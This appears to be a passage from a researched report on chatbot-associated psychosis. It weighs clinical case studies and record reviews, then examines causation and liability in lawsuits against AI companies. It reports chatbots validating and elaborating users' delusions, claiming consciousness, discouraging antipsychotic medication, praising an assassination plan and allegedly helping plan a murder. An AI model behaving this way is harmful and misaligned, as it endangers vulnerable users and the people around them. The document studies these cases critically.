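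First episodes were more common in the AI psychosis group (61 percent) than among patients with harmless AI use (18 percent) or with delusions about AI but no recorded use (29 percent). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that these patients are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers". Age doesn't fully explain the difference, since the patients with harmless use were about as young. But a doctor seeing a psychotic patient for the first time will probably ask more about what changed beforehand, and so may be more likely to hear about a chatbot.

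### The missing elaborating cases

The raters found no elaborating cases, although chatbots add to delusions in many replies in scripted tests and chat logs. The most likely explanation is that the notes lacked the necessary detail. A doctor can learn that a chatbot agreed with a patient by asking the patient, but usually needs the transcript to learn whether the chatbot supplied parts of the delusion, such as a secret organisation or a plan. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, observes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it.

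The raters could assign each patient only one role, which makes the problem worse. If a chatbot both agreed with a delusion and added to it, the raters had to choose one role, and agreement is easier to find in a doctor's note.

Clinical notes can leave out much of what a chatbot did, as in Østergaard's case of a Danish man in his twenties. In the emergency department, he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. Months after his discharge, his psychiatrist read the whole log. ChatGPT had helped build a story about a secret resistance movement, which he and the chatbot called "the Herd", and had connected his thoughts to events in the news. It had also urged him to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him. A rater with only the emergency note would have had little basis for choosing the elaborating role.

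Doctors who examine cases more closely have reported chatbots elaborating on delusions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento who in one year evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies. In two of them, chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime, and in one of the two, the chatbot had elaborated on the psychotic thinking. Even if the Vanderbilt notes had been complete, finding no elaboration among 28 patients would be consistent with a true share of up to about 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

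### Danish records and press cases

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 people in contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and 12 June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had generated.

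The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, two assessors agreed that chatbot use might have been harmful. The largest group was 11 patients with delusions, followed by six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

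The 11 patients with delusions were 0.02 percent of the total, so recorded cases were rare in Denmark too. Privacy rules prevented Olsen and colleagues from describing individual patients. Their instructions to the assessors also listed chatbots that stimulate delusions and chatbots that are the object of delusions under one heading, so the published numbers don't show how often chatbots played each role.

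One advantage of the review over later studies is that it ended the day before The New York Times published the stories of Torres, Allyson and Taylor, so those stories can't have prompted the notes. But local doctors may have known of Østergaard's 2023 warning, since he works in the same region.

Newspaper stories contain more of the conversation than medical notes do, but less of the medical history. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected 20 cases from such stories for an article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Augustin and colleagues, the recurring themes were spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Morrin's team proposed that people can move from everyday use to a gradual drift away from reality, and then to acting on their false beliefs. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract based on about 15 cases,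 concluded that the evidence pointed to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than creating schizophrenia in people who did not have it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but cases reported in the press are poor evidence for it because reporters seldom have the medical records that would show when an illness began.

### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on both a patient's medical history and her chat logs. The patient, Ms A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

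A woman started using GPT-4o after being on call left her with what she described as a "36-hour sleep deficit". Among more ordinary requests, she asked whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night giving the chatbot details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

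Ms A introduced the idea of a hidden digital brother. ChatGPT then amplified it by reassuring her and elaborated it with the list and the tools. It is harder to say whether she would have become psychotic without the chatbot.

Doctors face a similar question when they suspect that a new drug has made a patient ill. They ask whether the illness began after the patient started the drug, whether it improves when the patient stops, whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again, and whether something else could explain it. Ms A recovered in hospital, returned to ChatGPT, and relapsed three months later. Her case seems to offer unusually complete evidence on these questions, although other things changed at the same times and might also explain her recovery and relapse.

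| | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intense use | Not reported | Long conversations again |
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then a sleepless night | Clonazepam at night as needed | Too little, because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate (a stimulant) | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | Taking it | Reduced | Taking it again |
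| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine, after two others | Stopped |

All the known changes would be expected to affect her illness in the same direction, so it could have followed the same course whether the chatbot, the lost sleep, the stimulant or the lack of an antipsychotic was decisive.

### Timing

Ms A used ChatGPT before her first recorded delusion, but she had already lost sleep and was already taking the stimulant when she did. Her question about a brother she was "supposed to find" could also have been an early symptom, in which case her illness began before ChatGPT first replied about him.

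The timing is stronger evidence against the chatbot being the cause in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, took large amounts of psilocybin and ketamine, along with some cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights while talking intensely with ChatGPT about a spiritual awakening. He had already used AI at home and at work for several years, but his symptoms began soon after he took the drugs. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause.

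The 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas had taken antipsychotics for about six weeks before his long evenings with Noah began. He had avoided drinking water for fear of "dissolving the messages" he thought he was receiving. The evenings therefore did not start his illness, but they could have prolonged it.

Two other cases fit an initiating role better. About three months before he entered hospital, the Danish man uploaded roughly 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. His delusions formed gradually over the following weeks of intense conversation. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, beginning three months before her parents took her to hospital. The chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives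 suggested that she had supernatural powers.

A longer interval makes it more likely that the chatbot use came first, but it also leaves more time for other causes. During those months the girl faced romantic rejection and pressure at school. The Danish man was finishing his thesis while a close relative was dying, and both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill.

### Withdrawal

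Ms A's delusions disappeared within a week in hospital. Her doctors gave her antipsychotics, stopped her stimulant and helped her to sleep, and Pierre and colleagues do not report whether she stopped using ChatGPT. Her recovery is therefore almost no evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to her delusions.

The care plan for Shah and Morrin's patient included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and he became less grandiose, but he was also taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and had stopped using drugs. He was still mildly manic when he later entered a second hospital, so restricting the chatbot had not ended the episode. He stopped olanzapine there and continued to improve over the next few weeks. The antipsychotic is therefore unlikely to explain the last part of his recovery, but time, sleep or abstinence from drugs could explain it instead of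 the loss of the chatbot.

The Danish man kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it kept confirming his delusions. By the fifth day his doctors no longer considered him psychotic, although he never took the olanzapine they prescribed. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get discharged, so his apparent recovery is not good evidence that the chatbot played no part in sustaining his delusions. Three weeks after leaving hospital he had no delusions, but the case report does not say when he stopped using ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether stopping helped.

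Even a clean withdrawal would have tested only whether the chatbot was sustaining these beliefs, not whether it had started them.

### Re-exposure

When an illness returns after a patient resumes a drug, doctors usually regard this as stronger evidence that the drug caused it than recovery after stopping the drug. Augustin and colleagues report that Ms A relapsed after she stopped her antipsychotic and started using the chatbot again. Pierre and colleagues, however, note that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they take this as support for the possibility that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal.

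By then her ChatGPT service had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She became psychotic again despite getting less validation, which suggests that strong validation was not necessary for the second episode. It may still have been necessary for the first, because in the second she had an earlier delusion to return to. Her delusions now also involved ChatGPT itself, which she believed was "phishing" her and taking over her phone.

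It would have been a much better test of ChatGPT's role if Ms A had returned to it while she was sleeping well, taking cariprazine and avoiding the stimulant. Doctors should not arrange such a test, just as they should not give a patient a second dose of a drug that may have caused psychosis. But patients return to chatbots on their own, and a doctor who recorded their sleep and medication at the time could learn more from a relapse than from Ms A's case.

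### Other causes

None of the five patients was free of other pressures, but the possible biological causes differ greatly.

| Patient | Sleep | Drugs and medication | Earlier vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A, 26 | Severe loss before and during chatbot use | Stimulant and antidepressant | Depression, anxiety, "magical thinking" |
| Man in his thirties | About 5 hours in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | No diagnosis or known family history |
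| Man of 19 | Not reported | Skipped antipsychotic doses | Social anxiety, then psychosis |
| Girl of 13 | None for a week, by her history | Energy drinks | Anxiety, low mood, family history of mood disorder |
| Danish man in his twenties | About 8 hours a night, by smartwatch | Occasional alcohol | None known |

Of these cases, the Danish man's is the strongest evidence for an initiating role. But his family had noticed him sleeping less at the start of his illness, and a first manic episode can occur without a chatbot. The girl probably also had a viral infection. About two months after her mania began, she became depressed and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. That diagnosis makes it more likely that the chatbot brought forward or worsened an illness that was already developing.

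A chatbot can harm someone through other causes, such as sleep loss, so subtracting every other cause can understate the chatbot's effect. Ms A's first sleepless night was at work, but she spent the second using ChatGPT. The girl later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to her chatbot. If the chatbot kept her awake and sleep loss brought on her mania, the sleep loss is part of how the chatbot harmed her. A study that compared only users who had slept equally badly would leave out that part of the effect.

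Missed medication can also either result from the conversations or have a separate cause. Noah encouraged the 19-year-old to skip doses, and ChatGPT discouraged Shah and Morrin's patient from taking olanzapine, which he then refused, citing that advice. In both cases, the conversations were at least partly responsible for the missed treatment. Ms A also relapsed while off her antipsychotic, but her psychiatrist had stopped it, so her lack of medication can't be attributed to ChatGPT. A doctor therefore needs to know both when and why a patient stopped sleeping or taking medication.

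Shah and Morrin also cite an earlier report of a patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. The bromide explains the psychosis, but the chatbot may still have been a but-for cause, by giving the patient a mistaken belief about what was safe to take. The case did not involve a chatbot agreeing with a delusion, so a search of medical records for delusions that a chatbot encouraged could easily miss it.

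### Why clinics may not see a wave

Torous expected a wave of patients, but he told the Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists are generally not seeing people arrive at hospital saying, "AI caused this." At Vanderbilt, by contrast, clinicians began their study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that one Vanderbilt psychologist saw seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. These seven patients may overlap with the 28 in the study.

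The two impressions can be reconciled. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month for the whole medical centre. Even if the notes captured only one case in ten, the true number would be about seven a month, and many of the centre's clinicians would still go months without seeing a case.

Some cases certainly went unrecorded, because neither hospital system asked every patient about chatbots. The 19-year-old's team learned how much time he spent with Noah after his parents reported growing secrecy and a peer-support worker won his trust. The Danish man told a journalist about ChatGPT's part in his illness only about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases abroad. A clinic that relied on patients to say that AI had caused their illness would have missed both cases.

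In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 Danish patients "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the number of unrecorded cases could be almost anything, so we can't tell from this how large the problem is. He also thinks part of the increase in clinical notes mentioning chatbots comes from staff becoming more aware of them. The notes could therefore become more frequent even if the harm did not.

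The absence of a wave of cases, which Torous observed, is reasonable evidence against the idea that chatbots are initiating very large numbers of psychotic illnesses, but weak evidence about amplification. If chatbots were initiating that many illnesses, clinics would see more new patients whether or not anyone asked about AI. Amplification would be much harder to notice, because it mostly affects people who are already ill or soon would be. A doctor who didn't ask about chatbots would see familiar patients doing somewhat worse.

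### Joining chat logs to medical records

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. By autumn 2026, researchers were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry clinics to send in their conversations, according to UCSF Magazine.

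Karthik Sarma, who leads the study and helped write the report on Ms A, considers three ways heavy chatbot use could be related to psychosis. It may be only a symptom. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, which he thinks is unlikely in a person with no risk factors. Or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start earlier or become more severe.

Dated records can show whether a patient's illness began before their heavy chatbot use. If it did, the heavy use may be only a symptom of the illness, or the chatbot may also have made the illness worse. To tell which, researchers would have to compare patients who were equally ill at the start but used chatbots to different degrees, or whose chatbots answered differently.

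If the logs record the time of each message, they could also help researchers see whether sleepless nights began before the heavy use, as Ms A's did, or only once the conversations were under way. A run of messages at three, four and five in the morning shows that the user was awake. Prescription records could similarly show whether a patient stopped a drug before or after a chatbot advised stopping it.

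Sarma's more modest immediate aim is to find markers of an acute crisis in the logs, such as changes in wording or in how much a person writes. Such a marker could be useful even if it didn't cause the crisis. Like the studies of donated logs, this study may miss people who still believe their delusions.

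## Who is responsible under each role

Medical records and chat logs may one day show that a chatbot helped to make a particular person ill, but whether its maker should pay also depends on the maker's conduct. Courts therefore examine cause and conduct separately. Suppose a neighbour truthfully tells the man with the tap water that an inspector once found bacteria in the reservoir, and this starts his delusion. She is a but-for cause of it, yet few people would blame her. A company can also behave badly without causing harm, for example if it sells a recklessly designed chatbot to someone whose illness would have taken the same course anyway.

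### From cause to liability

Many of the suits over chatbots are in California. They usually combine claims of *negligence* (carelessness) and *product liability*, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful.

Either way, the claimant has to prove factual cause. California courts tell juries that the defendant's conduct must be a *substantial factor*, one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. The standard instruction usually adds the but-for test, under which conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. The two tests differ when either of two causes would have been enough, as with the forum and the chatbot, each of which would have convinced the man about his water. A substantial-factor test can count both as causes. The legal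 scholar Richard Wright's NESS test also counts both, because it treats conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with a mathematical definition of cause.

A negligent company is responsible only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen, though it need not have foreseen the particular delusion. Its responsibility therefore depends partly on what it could have known at the time. Østergaard published his warning in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, shortly before Brooks began his long conversation about mathematics. Augustin and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania amounts to half a million people a week. But OpenAI published the estimate only in October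 2025, so it alone can't show what the company knew that spring.

In California, a claimant alleging a *design defect* can argue that the product itself was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Evidence of a safer alternative helps the claimant. In scripted tests from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 supported delusions far less than GPT-4o did, which suggests that a safer design was feasible by then. OpenAI could reply that another Anthropic model from 2025, Claude Opus 4, answered much as ChatGPT had when reporters gave it parts of Brooks's conversation.

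In a *failure to warn* claim, the claimant has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't warn of it, and that a warning could have prevented the harm. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, so he might well have acted on a clear warning. Other users may not act on one, and in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, forewarned users still spiralled, though less often.

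Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, and predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) questions whether anyone can point to the piece of programming that produced a given reply. Claimants can answer that they are challenging decisions people made, such as adding memory or training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Even if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, the company may still lose the case. In 2023 a California judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed.

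### "More likely than not" and a relative risk of two

A civil claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which lawyers usually read as a probability above 50 percent. Some courts have turned this into a statistical threshold. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applied California law to families' claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. It held that families relying on statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

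The argument uses the excess fraction, which is one third at a relative risk of 1.5, one half at 2 and two thirds at 3. If a court knows only that a patient was a heavy chatbot user, this fraction is its best estimate of the probability that heavy use caused his illness. The fraction exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2.

Companies have a fair case for such a rule. In the earlier hypothetical, 45 heavy users fell ill, 15 more than expected. If all 45 won their suits, the company would pay for three times as many illnesses as it had added. The rule also stops a jury from inferring a cause from an alarming transcript and a sad outcome.

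But the rule leads to errors of its own. The company would pay nothing at a relative risk of 1.5, although its chatbot added 15 illnesses. At a relative risk of 3, it would pay for all 90 cases when the chatbot added only 60. The rule also fails to account for people whose illness the chatbot only brought forward, because the excess fraction can leave them out.

A more practical objection is that courts usually know much more about a claimant than which group he belongs to. With a relative risk of 1.5, the odds that heavy use caused his illness start at 1 to 2. Suppose he has a log in which the delusion first appears after a suggestion by the chatbot. If such logs are four times as common among people whom chatbots made ill as among those who would have fallen ill anyway, the log multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 2, or a probability of 67 percent. The *Daubert* court accepted in a footnote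 that claimants could combine a weaker study with other evidence in this way.

So far there is little evidence about chatbots to which the threshold can be applied. In the survey of young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of intensive AI use. That doesn't meet the threshold, because the survey measured risk, not illness, and couldn't show whether the risk or the intensive use came first. A court that insisted on a good study would have to reject every claim for now, including any valid ones. Companies can reply that if courts didn't require such evidence, anyone who fell ill after using a chatbot could sue.

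### When the user was already ill

Prior illness does not by itself defeat a claim, because a wrongdoer is liable for the harm the victim actually suffers, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Someone who carelessly injures a person with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

An American appeals court applied this idea to psychosis in *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970). A 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a car crash, but she began to behave strangely within minutes and later entered hospital with schizophrenia. The trial judge had in effect made the jury choose between the crash and an existing illness as the cause. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the crash could have brought on schizophrenia in a girl already predisposed to it. But the defendants were entitled to explore whether she would have developed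 it anyway, since that would affect the damages.

Whether a chatbot initiated or amplified an illness usually affects the amount of damages more than whether the claim succeeds. If a chatbot initiated an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, the company may owe damages for the whole illness. If an illness that was certain to begin at 30 began at 25 because of the chatbot, the company owes damages for the five extra years of illness and for any lasting worsening. If the illness had only a 40 percent chance of developing without the chatbot, a jury could reduce the damages for the years after 30 to reflect that chance. The claim fails on causation if heavy use was only a symptom of the illness and the chatbot had no effect on it.

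The suits filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025 include both kinds of allegation. The family of Zane Shamblin, 23, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Brooks sued the same day, as did Jacob Irwin, who had become convinced that he had found a way to travel faster than light. In a 2026 example of alleged amplification, a Californian with bipolar disorder says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

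His earlier illness could help him prove foreseeability but make causation harder to prove. If he told ChatGPT about his delusions, OpenAI can hardly argue that nothing in the conversation revealed the danger. But it can argue that bipolar disorder causes delusions and suicide attempts without any chatbot. If a claimant has no psychiatric history, the company has less basis for attributing the outcome to illness, but it also had less warning.

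Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, except where the defendant's negligence produced an impulse that the person could not control. The suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, is about suicide rather than delusions. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI argued his misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions. That defence would be weaker against a psychotic user, who may have been unable to choose how to use ChatGPT, and stronger against a user who deliberately worked around the safeguards while well.

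### The Windsor Castle intruder

For the elaborating role, Torous and his colleagues give the example of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, to kill the Queen. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the chatbot helped take the plan from idea to action. The dates in the judge's *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) suggest that the chatbot could have contributed much less than Torous implies.

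| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail conceives the plan, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| February to April | He applies for several military and police jobs, some to get closer to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and creates "Sarai" |
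| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act sooner, and Sarai reassures him |
| 25 December | He surrenders to a police officer in the castle grounds |

Chail had the aim and the weapon before he started using the chatbot. When he announced his plan, Sarai answered "That's very wise", according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. Chail also wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. That elaborated a small part of the plan, but Sarai mostly encouraged him, so "amplifying" is the better label for its effect on the plan. Sarai was also the object of a delusion, since Chail came to believe that an angel was speaking to him through the app and that they would be together after death.

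Two of the three psychiatrists thought the encouragement might have mattered. One, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, considered him particularly vulnerable to it because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. The prosecution's expert did not think Chail was psychotic, but thought the chatbot's support may have reinforced his intentions. Sarai may also have helped stop him. Chail told police that as he hid in the grounds, he remembered Sarai telling him earlier that month that his purpose was to live, and that this was why he gave himself up. A company sued over such a case would be entitled to cite that message along with the harmful ones.

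Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by December but had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He therefore held that Chail's responsibility was still significant, and sentenced him to nine years, beginning in hospital. He reduced the sentence for mental disorder but not separately for the chatbot's encouragement. The ruling does not settle whether Replika's maker did anything wrong, because a sentencing court considers only the defendant's guilt.

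### A killing in Connecticut

Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose receipt ChatGPT searched for hidden symbols, was a 56-year-old former technology worker with a history of mental health problems. In August 2025 he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had also interpreted his quarrels with her. Augustin and colleagues report that when she grew angry because he had switched off a shared printer, ChatGPT suggested that she was behaving like someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

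Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports that the estate calls this the first case to accuse an AI company of harming a third party. Soelberg's estate later sued separately in federal court over his suicide.

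The two suits could end differently although they concern the same chats. OpenAI can't accuse Adams of misusing ChatGPT, but in her case it can point to her son's crime. In the son's case, the question is whether the chats contributed to his suicide, and his illness is a more direct rival explanation. A jury might find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adams's death, because it had cast her as an enemy, but not in her son's. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the son's case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026).

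Elaboration matters most here because a paranoid man may suspect everyone around him, and a chatbot that supplies a name or a motive can change who gets hurt. The chatbot can then be a but-for cause of a particular killing even if it had no effect on whether the man became psychotic. In another case, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make where ChatGPT allegedly wrote the plan. A suit reported in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

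### Whose words they are

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. It covers a forum whose members persuade the man that his water is poisoned. It seems a poor fit for a chatbot that makes up the claim itself, because no other person wrote that reply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal's Anderson that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT produces.

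Companies have a better Section 230 defense when a chatbot only repeats what the user wrote. Courts have asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A neutral summary of a user's suspicion may add nothing harmful, but praise or confirmation does add something. Claimants therefore have their strongest response to the defense when the chatbot elaborated a delusion, and a reasonable one when it amplified a delusion by endorsing the belief.

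A company isn't liable for words merely because it is their source. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Companies will compare chatbots to the encyclopedia. Claimants will say that a chatbot, unlike a book, adapts to its user's illness, and that they object to this behaviour rather than to any idea.

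### When the belief is about the chatbot

A delusion about a chatbot does not show that the chatbot's design caused it, since patients have had delusions about the internet without ever using it. The case for blaming the design is stronger when the chatbot made the false claim about itself, the company could have prevented this, and the user began to believe the claim only after the chatbot made it.

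The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025, makes this kind of allegation against Google. According to Fortune (2026), he talked to a voice version of Gemini as his "AI wife", came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and went there in tactical gear. The family says the idea came from Gemini, which convinced him that it had a "fully-formed consciousness" and that he had been chosen to free it, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

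Both accounts could be true of the same conversation. Sarai similarly gave Chail conflicting answers. On 18 December he asked whether its love was only programming, and it said it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. A jury would need to know how often a chatbot corrected the false belief, how often it encouraged it, and which it did last. The tests by Moore and colleagues bear on whether the company could have done better. Grok 4.20 misrepresented its sentience nearly five times as often as GPT-5.4, so a company's choices evidently affect how common this behaviour is. But those tests date from 2026, so they are weaker evidence of what Google could have built in 2025.

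California's highest court dealt with a human version of this problem in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988). Recruiters for the Unification Church hid their affiliation from David Molko, a law graduate, and Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student. Both learned the truth before they formally joined, but joined anyway. The church argued that the lie therefore could not have caused them to join. The court held that a jury should decide whether the church's methods had by then left them unable to make an independent choice. It allowed their fraud claims to proceed but rejected a claim that threats of divine punishment amounted to false imprisonment, because religious freedom protected such teaching.

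Under the ruling, discovering a deception does not always end its effects, which helps claimants. A user who reads that Gemini is only an AI, after weeks of being told otherwise, might be in a position like Molko's. But the theory of coercive persuasion behind the ruling was contested even then, and Barker's finding that only about one in ten workshop guests joined the church is evidence against the theory's stronger versions. Fraud also requires a person who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The recruiters knew who they worked for, but a chatbot's claim to be conscious does not by itself prove that anyone at the company intended to deceive the user. Negligence and design defect are therefore a more natural basis for these claims.

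### What judges have decided so far

Judges have mostly ruled on whether and where these cases can proceed, not on whether a chatbot caused anyone's delusion. The most influential decision came in May 2025 in a Florida mother's suit against Character Technologies over her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Futurism reports that she was not persuaded at that stage that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

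The Tech Justice Law Project, which campaigns and litigates on the claimants' side, interprets the ruling to mean that Character.AI's language model is a product rather than a service. Companies can fairly answer that a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The ruling therefore did not prove causation, which was never tested in that case. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle several families' suits, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

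In California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Murphy (2026) ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI, including those by Brooks, Irwin and Adams's estate. The request for coordination covered eight of the suits, five of which concern deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). A defence-side article on Mondaq points out that the order doesn't address the merits.

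A court can also act before anyone has proved what caused a delusion. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it again to plan threats. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a further hearing. An order of this kind depends more on whether the chatbot might sustain the danger than on whether it started the belief.

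### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and many identical passages. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states say the products' harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions, and that sycophancy and imitated emotion manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

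These suits avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state enforcing a consumer protection law generally has to show that a company misled the public, not that a particular customer would have stayed well without the product. The four roles then matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI should have disclosed. A state could win without proving that ChatGPT initiated any delusion, but its win would do little to help Brooks or Irwin prove what happened to them.

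The suits have their own weak points. "Safe" is vague, and a company can argue that no reasonable customer takes it to mean that nobody will ever come to harm. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October. In *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026) found the suit's main concerns credible but thought several allegations lacked solid evidence.

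### Degrees of responsibility

Outside court, people often want to know how responsible each contributor was. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that works even when the but-for test fails. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

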